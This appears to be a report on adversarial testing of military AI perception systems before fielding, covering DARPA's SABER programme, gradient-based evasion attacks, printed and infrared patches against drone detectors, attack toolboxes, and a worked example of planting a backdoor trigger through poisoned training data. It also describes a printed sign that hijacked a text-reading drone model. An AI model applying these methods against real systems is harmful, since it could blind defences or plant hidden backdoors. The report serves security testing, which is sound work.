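# Counter-AI tools in security testing before an AI system is fielded

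## What counter-AI tools are and what ordinary testing leaves out

A counter-AI tool is software, hardware or a physical object made to degrade an AI system, deceive it or extract information from it. Armed forces have an interest in using such tools on an enemy's AI. They also use the tools on their own AI systems before fielding them, to find out how an enemy could make those systems fail. This report is mainly about that kind of security testing.

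A drone might carry a camera and an object detector, which is a model that finds and names things in images. To test the detector, its developers would hold back some of their labelled photographs from training and count how many of the vehicles in them it found. They would then fly the drone over a test range, in sun and in light rain, and count again. If the detector found 96 of every 100 vehicles both times (an invented figure), it would have done so when nobody was trying to fool it, for example by laying a specially computed pattern on a vehicle's roof, breaking into the store of training photographs, or interfering with the camera. The figure would be accurate for those tests but close to useless for predicting how the detector would perform once somebody tried to fool it.

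The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, uses much the same example. Its 2025 call for proposals to build and use counter-AI tools, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, includes a diagram of places where an enemy might get in. The diagram shows a drone with several sensors and an object detector for identifying targets.

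### Average cases and worst cases

An accuracy test measures average performance. The testers sample some conditions, the system does its job in each, and the score is the share it gets right. Write f for the detector, x for an image, y for the right answer, and L for an error count that is 1 when the detector is wrong and 0 when it is right. The test then estimates the average error over the sampled conditions:

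```
average of L( f(x), y )
```

With an opponent in the picture, a different number matters. Let A be the set of changes that the opponent is able to make to the scene. For each scene the opponent picks whichever change does the most damage, so the error becomes:

```
average of [ the largest L( f(a(x)), y ) over all changes a in A ]
```

The opponent can always do nothing, so the second number can't be lower than the first. The gap between them depends on the model and on A. The accuracy test doesn't estimate that gap, so two detectors that both score 96 per cent on it could have very different second numbers.

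Testers know that conditions in the field differ from their test data. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the public summary of the programme, researchers have worked extensively on robustness against natural degradation, such as the loss of accuracy when the environment shifts away from the training data. That work still concerns average performance. Fog affects scenes regardless of how well a detector handles them, but an opponent looks for the ones it handles badly.

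Some inputs that cause an AI system to fail look simple. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that repeated patterns, such as black-and-white stripes, can disrupt the algorithms and models that estimate the distance between a camera and an object. A vehicle or robot may then misjudge how far away an obstacle is. A random sample of streets would contain a few ordinary striped objects among thousands of harmless scenes, but an attacker can tune the pattern and put it exactly where the camera will see it.

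*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated race between two AI agents. One agent fell over in unusual ways, which was enough to make the other malfunction and never finish. Testing against sensible opponents would not have revealed this weakness. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues also suggest that in some fields the main concern may be one rare catastrophic failure, and that the overall share of successful attacks may be a poor measure of that risk.

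The second formula also holds the model f fixed, but a real attacker may change it. DARPA describes a possible attack in which someone gets into the data store used to retrain a perception model and corrupts the data, so that the model does worse in one environment "while still performing well on test ranges". The accuracy test then helps the attacker, because the good score gets the damaged model into service.

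### The terms

In *adversarial test and evaluation*, a team plays an enemy trying to make the system fail. Most of the related terms below follow DARPA's definitions.

An *attack effect* is the impact an attacker wants to have on an AI-enabled system, one that lets the attacker manipulate the system's output and so degrades or denies its operation. An *attack vector* is the method that causes the effect. DARPA's examples are physical changes to the surroundings that induce errors, cyber intrusion that alters the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and electronic warfare against a sensor that feeds the AI. Electronic warfare uses electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive or degrade sensors and links. An *attack chain*, which DARPA calls an "AI kill chain", is a sequence of steps that uses one or more vectors to reach an effect.

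These definitions exclude some attacks on systems that use AI. If a team breaks into a driverless vehicle and alters the model's weights or its sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly, that is an attack effect. If the team breaks in and turns the wheels directly, leaving the AI alone, DARPA rules the attack out of scope, even if the result is the same. The programme exists to learn about weaknesses that come with the use of AI, and the US military already has established procedures for testing against ordinary cyber attack. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells bidders to concentrate on the AI-specific features of the target and to treat cyber and electronic means as ways of getting to them.

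The *system under test* is the AI-enabled system that the testers evaluate. It is best defined broadly to include the sensors, data, model and software. Even if no one can fool the model in isolation, an intruder could still compromise the system by replacing the pictures before they reach the model.

The *red team* plays the attacker, and the *blue team* owns or operates the system and defends it. DARPA describes a red team as a group of experts who emulate a potential adversary and try various methods of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition, which adds that the team's members are "authorized and organized" to do this and that their purpose is to improve security. Authorisation is the main difference between a tester and an intruder, since both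 may use the same methods.

Military testing comes in two broad kinds. *Developmental testing* happens during design, to find faults while engineers can still fix them. *Operational testing*, the kind SABER concerns, puts the system into realistic conditions of use to judge whether it is fit to field. DARPA's definition of operational testing already includes an enemy, in the form of a red team, and an environment that closely matches a contested deployment.

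Models also come in two broad kinds. A *discriminative* model interprets data, for example by classifying an image or detecting the objects in it. A *generative* model produces something new, such as text or a picture. SABER covers only discriminative models, on the grounds that near-term military systems will use them widely, and DARPA told bidders to assume a small discriminative model on board the drone and no large language models anywhere in the exercises. This choice is reasonable for hardware due in service within a few years, but it leaves out attacks like the one in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, which describes an experiment on systems that steer with a model able to read text as well as interpret images. A printed sign with well-chosen words made a simulated drone land on a roof crowded with people, when an empty one was available, in 68.1 per cent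 of attempts.

The red team's knowledge of a system can matter as much as its actions. DARPA plans to vary this knowledge in SABER across four *access levels*. With *white-box* access, the attacker has everything, including the model's design and weights. With *gray-box* access, the attacker has only part of this information, perhaps the general type of model and the make of the camera. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only feed in inputs and see the outputs. With *hidden-box* access, which the person who asked DARPA about it called "no box", the attacker has even less. They may have watched the drone fly over, and must design the attack on a substitute.

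White-box tests assume the enemy knows the model's inner workings, which is useful for finding faults. A hidden-box test is closer to what an enemy could do without a spy or a captured drone. The results can differ greatly, because an attack computed on one model then has to work on another. Shipp and colleagues note that this especially matters to governments, whose models may not be openly available to attackers, and that simple changes to how a model learns can stop a previously successful adversarial example from working.

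### Attacking an enemy's AI and testing one's own

"Counter-AI" has two meanings in military writing, and authors do not always separate them. An essay on the Australian defence site The Forge mostly uses the first, which is breaking other countries' AI systems. It argues that Australia should specialise in this because it cannot outspend China or the United States on military AI. One proposal is the "data desert", a zone in which jamming, false signals and operational silence deprive an enemy's surveillance AI of usable data. Another is to flood that AI with decoys and behaviour improbable enough to defeat its classifications. The essay reports no trial of either proposal. In this offensive sense, counter-AI extends beyond computed patterns to measures such as keeping quiet.

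The second meaning of counter-AI is testing one's own system, which uses the same tools. The Forge, for example, lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free code library, among off-the-shelf kits that could let criminals and rogue states spoof or blind an AI. DARPA has funded improvements to the same library so that researchers can check their defences.

SABER also straddles the line between testing one's own systems and attacking an adversary's. Its exercises attack American systems with the cooperation of the people who supply them, but when a prospective bidder asked whether proposals could include means of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". The agency also said that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities, not in defence, and that making the blue team's systems more robust was not part of the programme, although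 the blue team would get feedback. Anyone who wants the faults repaired will therefore have to arrange that separately. Contractors' publicity can suggest otherwise. Kitware (2026), a software company with a two-year, $4 million SABER contract, announced that it would develop techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks" along with evaluation tools.

A tester using a counter-AI tool can get the blue team's permission, ask for the model's weights, run the attack forty times and read the logs afterwards. Someone using the same tool against an enemy drone can do none of this and may get only one attempt.

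### From the first adversarial examples to SABER

The research behind these tools is about twelve years old. The first reference in DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), the January notice that announced SABER, is *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a December 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers later showed that an attacker could also corrupt training data, place printed patterns in a scene to mislead a detector, and copy a model by sending it queries. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the attacks grew more complex while requiring less and less knowledge of the target system.

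Funding came more slowly. Strout (2019), in *The 3 major security threats to AI*, reported an estimate by Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that less than one per cent of the money going into AI development addressed such vulnerabilities. This is one person's estimate, and it is now old.

DARPA's first large programme on the problem was GARD. In the original solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, the agency asked for theory, algorithms and evaluation frameworks that would make machine learning more robust to attack. So the aim was defence, and testing was a way to check whether a defence worked. By 2020 GARD was running alongside TrojAI, an intelligence-community programme on "trojans", harmful behaviour hidden inside a model.

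Shipp and colleagues wrote their paper that year for a working group on adversarial AI drawn from the US Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They said that most research on defence covered only the model and left out the rest of the pipeline, from data collection to deployment. AI would need something like the red-team exercises, penetration tests and audits used in ordinary computer security, they wrote, but researchers had not sufficiently investigated methods for evaluating a model's security. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer and one of the seven authors, later became SABER's programme manager at DARPA.

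In December 2021 DARPA released a set of tools from the GARD programme to the public (DARPA, 2021). Armory is a virtual testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario. It draws its attacks largely from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside the programme. APRICOT is a set of images for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world. The last item, from Google Research, is a collection of defences known to be broken, which people can use to practise finding out why a defence fails. DARPA included it because developers kept believing that a defence worked across many attacks and then discovering that a minor variation defeated it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, points to these tools on its website.

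They are laboratory tools all the same. Armory is virtual, and the person running it decides what the attacker may touch.

### The gap that DARPA claims

DARPA opened SABER to bidders in March 2025, arguing that almost all tests of attacks of this kind had been run under favourable conditions. In most earlier work, it said, researchers had full white-box access and direct control of the model's inputs, so they didn't have to consider how an enemy would obtain the weights or how the attack would physically reach the system. A printed pattern in a field has to work from different angles and distances, in changing light and weather, and through whatever processing the sensor applies. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as an upper bound and considers it an open question whether attacks come close to that in practice. It also claims that there is no well-developed capability for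 assessing deployed military AI in operational conditions.

An agency asking for proposals has a reason to describe the gap as wide, but its point about laboratory conditions is supported by a study that reached a less worried conclusion. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from an AI. They found many of them infeasible to design and deploy because they require too much knowledge of the target or depend on impractical attack vectors. Older, non-AI methods were often cheaper and more effective. The researchers concluded that such adversarial attacks pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies.

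Zhang and colleagues and DARPA both hold that laboratory results overstate what an enemy could do. Zhang and colleagues think the true risk is lower for one class of attack, while DARPA holds that nobody has measured it. DARPA is also concerned about a wider range of threats, including corrupted training data and interference with sensors as well as hidden objects. A field exercise could settle some of this, and it would be useful even if most attacks failed.

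DARPA has since begun to fund the work. It has awarded a $3.9 million contract in addition to Kitware's, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Both contracts are small by defence standards, and DARPA had warned bidders that the budget was limited.

### Why attacks on military AI matter now

Militaries are starting to depend on these systems for decisions as well as for sensing. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that AI brings no new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that once commanders rely on it, interference with data, models or computing hardware can affect an alliance's ability to see, decide and act under pressure. The claim that AI brings no new kind of vulnerability seems too strong, though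 the claim about the consequences is harder to dispute. A pattern on a roof can blind a detector without any intrusion into a computer, and a cyber audit would not look for it.

The fullest recent treatment is RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which RAND Europe published on 29 September 2026 for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. It examines strategic stability, roughly the absence of strong pressures towards war or escalation. The researchers worked through five scenarios, and RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises their findings. Attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence towards offence. Non-state groups can carry them out, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications systems, an attack on the conventional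 forces could accidentally reach the nuclear forces. The scenarios illustrate what might happen but cannot show how likely it is.

RAND's finding most relevant to testing is that when an AI model fails in a crisis, its owners may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack, and may blame an adversary who did nothing. AI models are fragile and fail even when no one attacks them. A record, made beforehand, of how the system behaves under known attacks should help its owners tell the difference, although RAND's recommendations focus more on sharing information with allies, reviewing incidents afterwards and keeping fallback options.

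RAND also found that even a perceived vulnerability undermines the credibility of a country's defence with allies and adversaries. This gives governments reason both to test their systems and to keep the results quiet. DARPA requires participants in the SABER exercises to hold at least a SECRET clearance and reviews anything they want to publish.

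## Tools that change what the system sees

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model itself. The attacker might slightly alter the pixels of an image or place a printed sheet on the roof of a vehicle. Evasion tools help the attacker search for the most damaging change within a given limit.

Call the input x, the right answer y and the change d. An accuracy test counts each answer as right or wrong, but that count gives a search little to go on, since most small changes leave it exactly where it was. Attackers use the model's *loss* instead. This number rises gradually as the model's answer gets further from the right one, and developers train a model by adjusting its weights to bring the loss down. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to push the loss up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial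 Attacks*, state the problem in essentially this form:

```
find the d that makes Loss( x + d, y ) as large as possible,
while changing no pixel by more than e
```

The size limit e is necessary because an attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a truck with one of a tree, and the model would be correct to label it "tree".

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear model, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The weights average 0.01 in absolute size, some positive and some negative, and the model reports a vehicle because the total is 0.8 above its threshold. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the full range. They darken the pixels with positive weights and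 brighten those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the total down:

```
10,000 pixels × 0.01 average weight × 0.01 change = 1.0
```

The total ends up 0.2 below the threshold, so the model no longer reports a vehicle. On average, each pixel contributed only one ten-thousandth of a point.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the total, because about half the changes would push it up and half would push it down. If all the weights were the same size, the typical shift would be about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. A detector can therefore do well in tests with grainy or rain-spotted images and still fail against a computed change that is no larger. Goodfellow and his colleagues trained networks on images with random noise added, but the attack still fooled those networks 86 to 90 per cent of the time, about as often as it fooled a network without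 the extra training.

They also tested a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary images and 99 per cent of attacked ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave in a nearly linear way close to any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the opposite: the networks behaved less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the worked example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it is a poor guide to what happens inside a modern detector. The attack based on the linear argument still works on deep networks.

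### One step, then many

For a network, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel. The *gradient* is the list of those slopes, one for each pixel, and the same calculation that developers use in training produces all of them in a single pass. The one-step method, called the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the direction of each slope and moves every pixel by the full limit:

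```
d = e × sign( slope of the loss at each pixel )
```

Goodfellow and colleagues changed a well-known network's answer about a photograph by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. When they allowed larger changes, a network misclassified 87 per cent of the attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6 per cent. A system that asks a human to check only its low-confidence answers would have let nearly all of these errors through.

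The slopes change as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot or head the wrong way. The iterated method, *projected gradient descent*, takes a small step, recalculates the slopes and steps again. Whenever the total change goes over the limit, the method trims it back, which is the "projection":

```
next image = trim( current image + a × sign( slopes at current image ) )
```

Here a is the size of each step, and the trimming keeps every pixel within e of its original value. Testers usually start from several random points within this limit and keep the worst result.

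To test how close projected gradient descent gets to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on slopes alone would do much better. They accepted that isolated, much worse points could exist. Ruling those out takes a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness. Eight years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still described projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack.

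### Two scores and what moves them

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right once the attacker has changed them. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated aim. Careful studies leave out of the second score any input that the model already got wrong, since nobody needed to attack it. If the aim is any wrong answer at all, and no attack accidentally corrects a mistake, the two scores are related:

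```
attack success rate = 1 − ( accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack )
```

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images to make it more resistant, a method called adversarial training. They then tested it against a range of attacks, all with a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. The last column below applies the formula to their accuracy figures.

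| Attack | Model used to compute it | Accuracy | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% | – |
| One step | The target itself | 56.1% | 35.7% |
| 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% | 26.5% |
| 7 steps | A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% | 1.5% |

The network is the same in all these rows. A contractor who ran only the weakest attack could report that the model was almost unaffected, while a tester with full access and a little more computing time would find that it failed on more than half the images. A figure for accuracy under attack therefore means little unless the report also gives the attack, the number of steps and the attacker's access.

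The size limit matters just as much. If the earlier linear model correctly classifies three vehicle images by margins of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, a limit of 0.005 per pixel shifts the score by 0.5 and overturns one of them, so the attack's success rate is 33 per cent. The rate rises to 67 per cent at a limit of 0.01 and 100 per cent at 0.02, while accuracy under attack falls from 67 per cent to 33 and then to zero. All three sets of figures are correct, so a supplier or a critic could report whichever one suited their case.

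Real networks behave in a similar way, though less smoothly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that limit. They also criticised an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy at a limit of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, which no classifier could get right, so a high score at that limit shows that the attack was weak. The right limit depends on whether people will also see the images. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger change is more likely to fool the model but easier for a person to notice. If no person checks a drone's video, it doesn't matter how noticeable the change is.

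### When the attacker cannot see the model

An attacker without the weights can't calculate the slopes, but may be able to measure them by changing one pixel, submitting the image and seeing how much the score changes. For an image of 10,000 pixels, one full set of slopes would take about 10,000 submissions, and the iterated method needs a new set at every step. Practical query attacks reduce this work by changing many pixels together or by not using slopes at all. In aerial imagery, Tang and colleagues used differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate patterns, mixes them and retains the ones that lower the detector's score.

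All query attacks need feedback, which an enemy on the ground usually can't get from a drone's detector. A success rate after 50,000 queries is some evidence of how vulnerable the model is but weak evidence of what that enemy could do, so test reports should give the number of queries with the rate.

The other approach needs no feedback from the target. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the change on a substitute model they have full access to, then tries it on the real one. The substitute may be a public model of the same general type, or a copy the attacker built from the target's answers. This can work because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks for the same task, one on attacked images. Attacks computed on the ordinary network fooled it 89.4 per cent of the time, and attacks computed on the other network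 fooled the ordinary one 40.9 per cent of the time.

The last two rows of the table show how much an attack's success depends on the substitute. Both substitutes had the same design as the target. One had also had the same kind of training, and attacks computed on it fooled the target about a quarter of the time. The other was trained only on ordinary images, and its attacks had almost no effect. A hidden-box test that finds no weakness may have used a bad substitute, so testers should try several and report which ones they used.

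### From pixels to objects

To change pixels after the camera has captured them, an enemy would have to gain access to the data feed by cyber or electronic means. A printed *adversarial patch* changes the scene instead, so the camera captures the patch directly.

A pattern computed for one photograph usually fails in the next one, taken from a metre to the left. Researchers deal with this by searching for a single pattern that works on average across all the views they expect:

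```
find the pattern p that makes the average of
Loss( view t of the scene containing p, y )
as large as possible, over many views t
```

Each view has its own angle, distance and lighting. A pattern that works well on average can still fail in particular views, so a field test has to cover the full range of conditions and report the results for each view.

The best-known early demonstration is the road-sign study by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. To design stickers for the signs, they photographed real signs from different positions, added artificial variations, confined the pattern to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier identify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the stationary test images, taken at 15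 combinations of distance and angle. When they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of the sampled video frames. On a second network, the success rate was higher in the drive-by test (87.5 per cent) than in the stationary test (80 per cent).

The study also shows how the stated aim affects the score. A poster version of a right-turn sign made the classifier give the wrong answer the attackers had chosen in 11 of 15 positions, a success rate of 73 per cent. The classifier gave a different wrong answer in the other four positions, so the rate would have been 100 per cent if the aim had been any misreading.

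But Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With roughly random crops, the targeted success rate on the first network fell to 70 per cent. A drone or car has nobody to crop its images, so it needs a detector that finds objects in the whole frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed for this reason that the signs threatened real systems, although Eykholt's group reported soon afterwards that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. Military systems mostly use detectors, so results on hand-cropped images can't be applied to them without a new test.

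### Printed patches seen from the air

Recent work has turned to drone imagery, where a vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patches with full access to a vehicle detector and compared two main placements: a single sheet on the roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and a set of strips on the ground around the vehicle. When they pasted the patches into images, the ground strips cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5 per cent on average, against 72.6 per cent for the roof sheet.

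The strips reduced the detector's confidence more than the roof sheet did in the pasted images, but the roof sheet worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee filmed from about 40 metres up and divided the detector's average confidence with a patch by its average confidence without one. The roof sheet left between 20 and 34 per cent of the confidence, close to its result in the pasted images. The strips left about 15 per cent in the pasted images, but 43 per cent in one outdoor test and 75 per cent in another. Woo and Lee attributed the roof sheet's advantage to its consistent visibility.

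The headline range for the roof sheet leaves out results from a second site, a car park filmed by a drone at about 60 metres. There, the sheet reduced the system's confidence to 21 per cent of its original level in shade, but only to 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in sunlight. The table of physical results also cites an earlier work, so some of these measurements may not be new. Lower confidence also doesn't always mean a missed vehicle, since a score that falls from 0.9 to 0.45 hides the vehicle if the system's threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.4.

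The measured effect of a patch depends on what it is compared with. In the digital tests, average precision (a summary of how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms) fell from 56.2 per cent with no patch to 6.0 per cent with the computed roof patch and 20.0 per cent with a random pattern of the same size. Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns caused most of the damage, but this seems not to hold for the roof patch's effect on precision, since the random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Their confidence measure fits the conclusion better, with a reduction of 72.6 per cent for the computed pattern against 29.1 per cent for the random one. Covering most of a car's roof with anything makes the car harder to recognise, and a score that uses the bare car as its baseline includes this effect in the attack's result.

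Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built the comparison into their main score. They worked in a simulated city, with ten vehicle models seen from 20 to 60 metres up. They used seven of the vehicles to compute a two-metre roof decal and tested it on the other three. They counted a vehicle only if the model had found it in the unaltered image, and from the success rate of the computed decal they subtracted the success rate of an ordinary design of the same size. These are results for four of their eleven models, from a single run:

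| Model | Access | Computed decal | Ordinary design | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (labels each pixel) | Transfer | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6% |
| SegFormer-B0 (labels each pixel) | White-box | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7% |
| RetinaNet (detector) | White-box | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | Transfer | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

Most of the apparent successes against the two detectors would have happened with any decal, and no detector in the study had a net rate above 2.6 per cent. The decal did far more harm to DeepLabv3, which was not used to compute it, than to the two models that were. White-box access usually helps an attacker against a given model, but here the choice of target mattered more than access.

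The team also tested the common assumption that an attack weakens when it is limited to colours a real printer can produce. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the available range 46 per cent less colourful than such studies usually assume. Restricting the decal to the measured colours made it weaker against some models, but it raised the net rate for three of the six standard pixel-labelling models, including a 12-point rise for DeepLabv3. Distance is a harder limit to overcome, because any detail too fine for the camera to resolve from that height averages away before the image reaches the model.

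Finally, Shrestha and colleagues stuck scaled-down decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances. The attack never worked. They report an upper bound of 13.3 per cent on the true success rate, which is above the 12.1 per cent found in simulation. If they used the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this bound corresponds to 21 trials. As they acknowledge, the experiment therefore couldn't distinguish an attack that fails in the physical world from one that works as well as it did in simulation.

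Older field studies of patches disagree. Du and colleagues installed patches on and near real cars and found that the attack worked physically as well as digitally. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches became less effective as the camera moved away. Hartnett and colleagues printed patches for use against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argued much the same about hiding objects from military AI in general. Testers can most safely conclude that a patch can lower the confidence of a detector viewing it from tens of metres above, but that digital success rates don't predict by how much.

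### Heat, and two sensors at once

Many military sensors work in infrared. DARPA's slides for prospective SABER bidders illustrate the programme with imagined physical attacks on an infrared target-recognition system, including a decoy and camouflage. An infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so an infrared patch has to make part of the target look hotter or colder than it should.

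*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes cold patches for hiding pedestrians. Most earlier infrared attacks had to compute a new pattern for each person, pose or scene, but this one uses a single pattern for all of them. The researchers tested it digitally on five sets of infrared images and nine detectors, then in physical trials, where it succeeded 92.59 per cent of the time, far better than the aerial results. One likely reason is that the pattern consists of large, smooth shapes, which a camera blurs less than fine texture. However, the figure applies to people on foot and is weak evidence of how well the method would hide a vehicle from a drone.

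*AdvDyn* (2026), published this month, reports an infrared patch that fooled a widely used detector in 81.18 per cent of attempts on test images and cut its average precision from 98.28 to 37.77 per cent. When the researchers varied the patch, its size and contrast mattered most. The success rate was 82.44 per cent at one extreme of the grey scale and 60.39 per cent at the other. If size and contrast account for most of the effect, a plain cold rectangle might also do quite well. The researchers used a plain black square as a baseline, and a tester judging any infrared patch should ask for the same comparison.

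Combining visible and infrared cameras makes an attacker's job harder, because a pattern that fools one might be invisible to the other. However, *CDUPatch* (2025) shows that one patch can mislead both. Colours differ in how they appear in infrared, and the researchers trained a model to predict that appearance so they could design the patch for both sensors. They then put a patch on a real car and tested it on detectors that they had not used to compute it. It worked against varied backgrounds, as long as the angle between patch and camera stayed within about 50 degrees. A test plan therefore can't assume that a second sensor will catch what the first one misses.

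The UK has paid for physical patches as well. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, an April 2025 case study from the government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), describes the work of Advai, a small British company that tests AI systems by trying to break them. DASA began funding Advai in 2020, and the company then worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on printable patterns that disrupt computer vision. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, says the patterns might make a drone classify a van as a tree or fail to detect a vehicle. He also says the company can compute them with or without access to the model and can make them resemble existing patterns so that people don't notice them.

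These are the company's own claims in an account meant to show that public money was well spent. DASA gives no success rates, distances or comparison with an ordinary pattern. The case study is therefore evidence that the British government wants this capability for testing, but not that the patches work in the field.

### What the toolboxes do

Testers seldom program these attacks from scratch. An evasion toolbox takes a model (or a connection to one), a set of inputs with their correct answers, an attack, and settings such as the size limit and the number of steps. It runs the attack and returns the altered inputs. The tester then runs the model on these inputs and calculates its accuracy under attack or the attack's success rate. CleverHans, one of the earliest toolboxes, works this way. Its routine for the one-step attack takes the size limit as a setting and can keep pixel values within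 the range of a valid image.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers much more. It handles images, audio, video, text and tabular data, and works with several of the software frameworks used to build models. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) rate it the more comprehensive and modular of the tools they compare, but say it is hard to learn, particularly for anyone who needs a custom attack. It depends on researchers to add their own new methods, so it may lack the newest attacks.

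Microsoft's Counterfit automates security testing and doesn't depend on a particular type of model or computing environment, so it suits a red team that has to test many systems quickly. According to Lempinen and colleagues, its fixed configuration adapts poorly to complex or changing attacks. Armory, DARPA's virtual testbed, runs attacks like these inside scenarios.

Testers can't use these tools alone to determine whether an attack was strong enough. The tools run the methods and settings someone has chosen, and a model can score well because the step count was too low or its defence happens to block that one method. To find out, the red team has to redesign the attack to beat the particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack and still takes skill.

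These tools also attack only what the tester connects them to. A fielded system may filter noise or rescale data before it reaches the model, which could remove a pattern that worked in the toolbox or open a weakness that the toolbox never tested. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories want assessors to have the data-processing steps, training data and evaluation data as well as the finished system, and ideally to begin the assessment before deployment.

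DARPA told bidders in March 2025 that the tools for operational red-teaming were inadequate, on a slide that linked to both Counterfit and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Such toolboxes can compute a pattern and score it on stored images, but someone still has to print the pattern, put it on a vehicle and fly the drone over it.

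## Tools that corrupt the training data or copy the model

Poisoning tools corrupt a model's training data to create a weakness in the model, whereas evasion tools look for weaknesses in a finished model. The red team first has to get its records into the training data. It can break into the data store, publish material that the developers later collect, or, in a test, ask the blue team to add the records.

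Suppose a developer has 10,000 aerial photographs (all the figures in this example are invented). A tester adds 100 more, each showing a truck with a small yellow square on its roof and each labelled "shed". Training then adjusts the weights to bring down the total loss:

```
total loss = loss on 10,000 clean photographs + loss on 100 poisoned ones
```

The network can do well on both the clean and the poisoned photographs. No clean photograph contains a yellow square, so treating the square as a sign of a shed causes no extra mistakes on those, and it matches the false labels on the poisoned ones. Most networks also have more weights than their main task needs, which leaves room for the extra rule. The held-out photographs used for the accuracy test contain no yellow squares either, so the score stays the same. An enemy who knows about the square can then paint one on a truck to make the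 network label it a shed.

This is a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. Testers measure at least the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate on inputs that contain the trigger, both of which are high when the backdoor is effective.

### Damage, backdoors and correct labels

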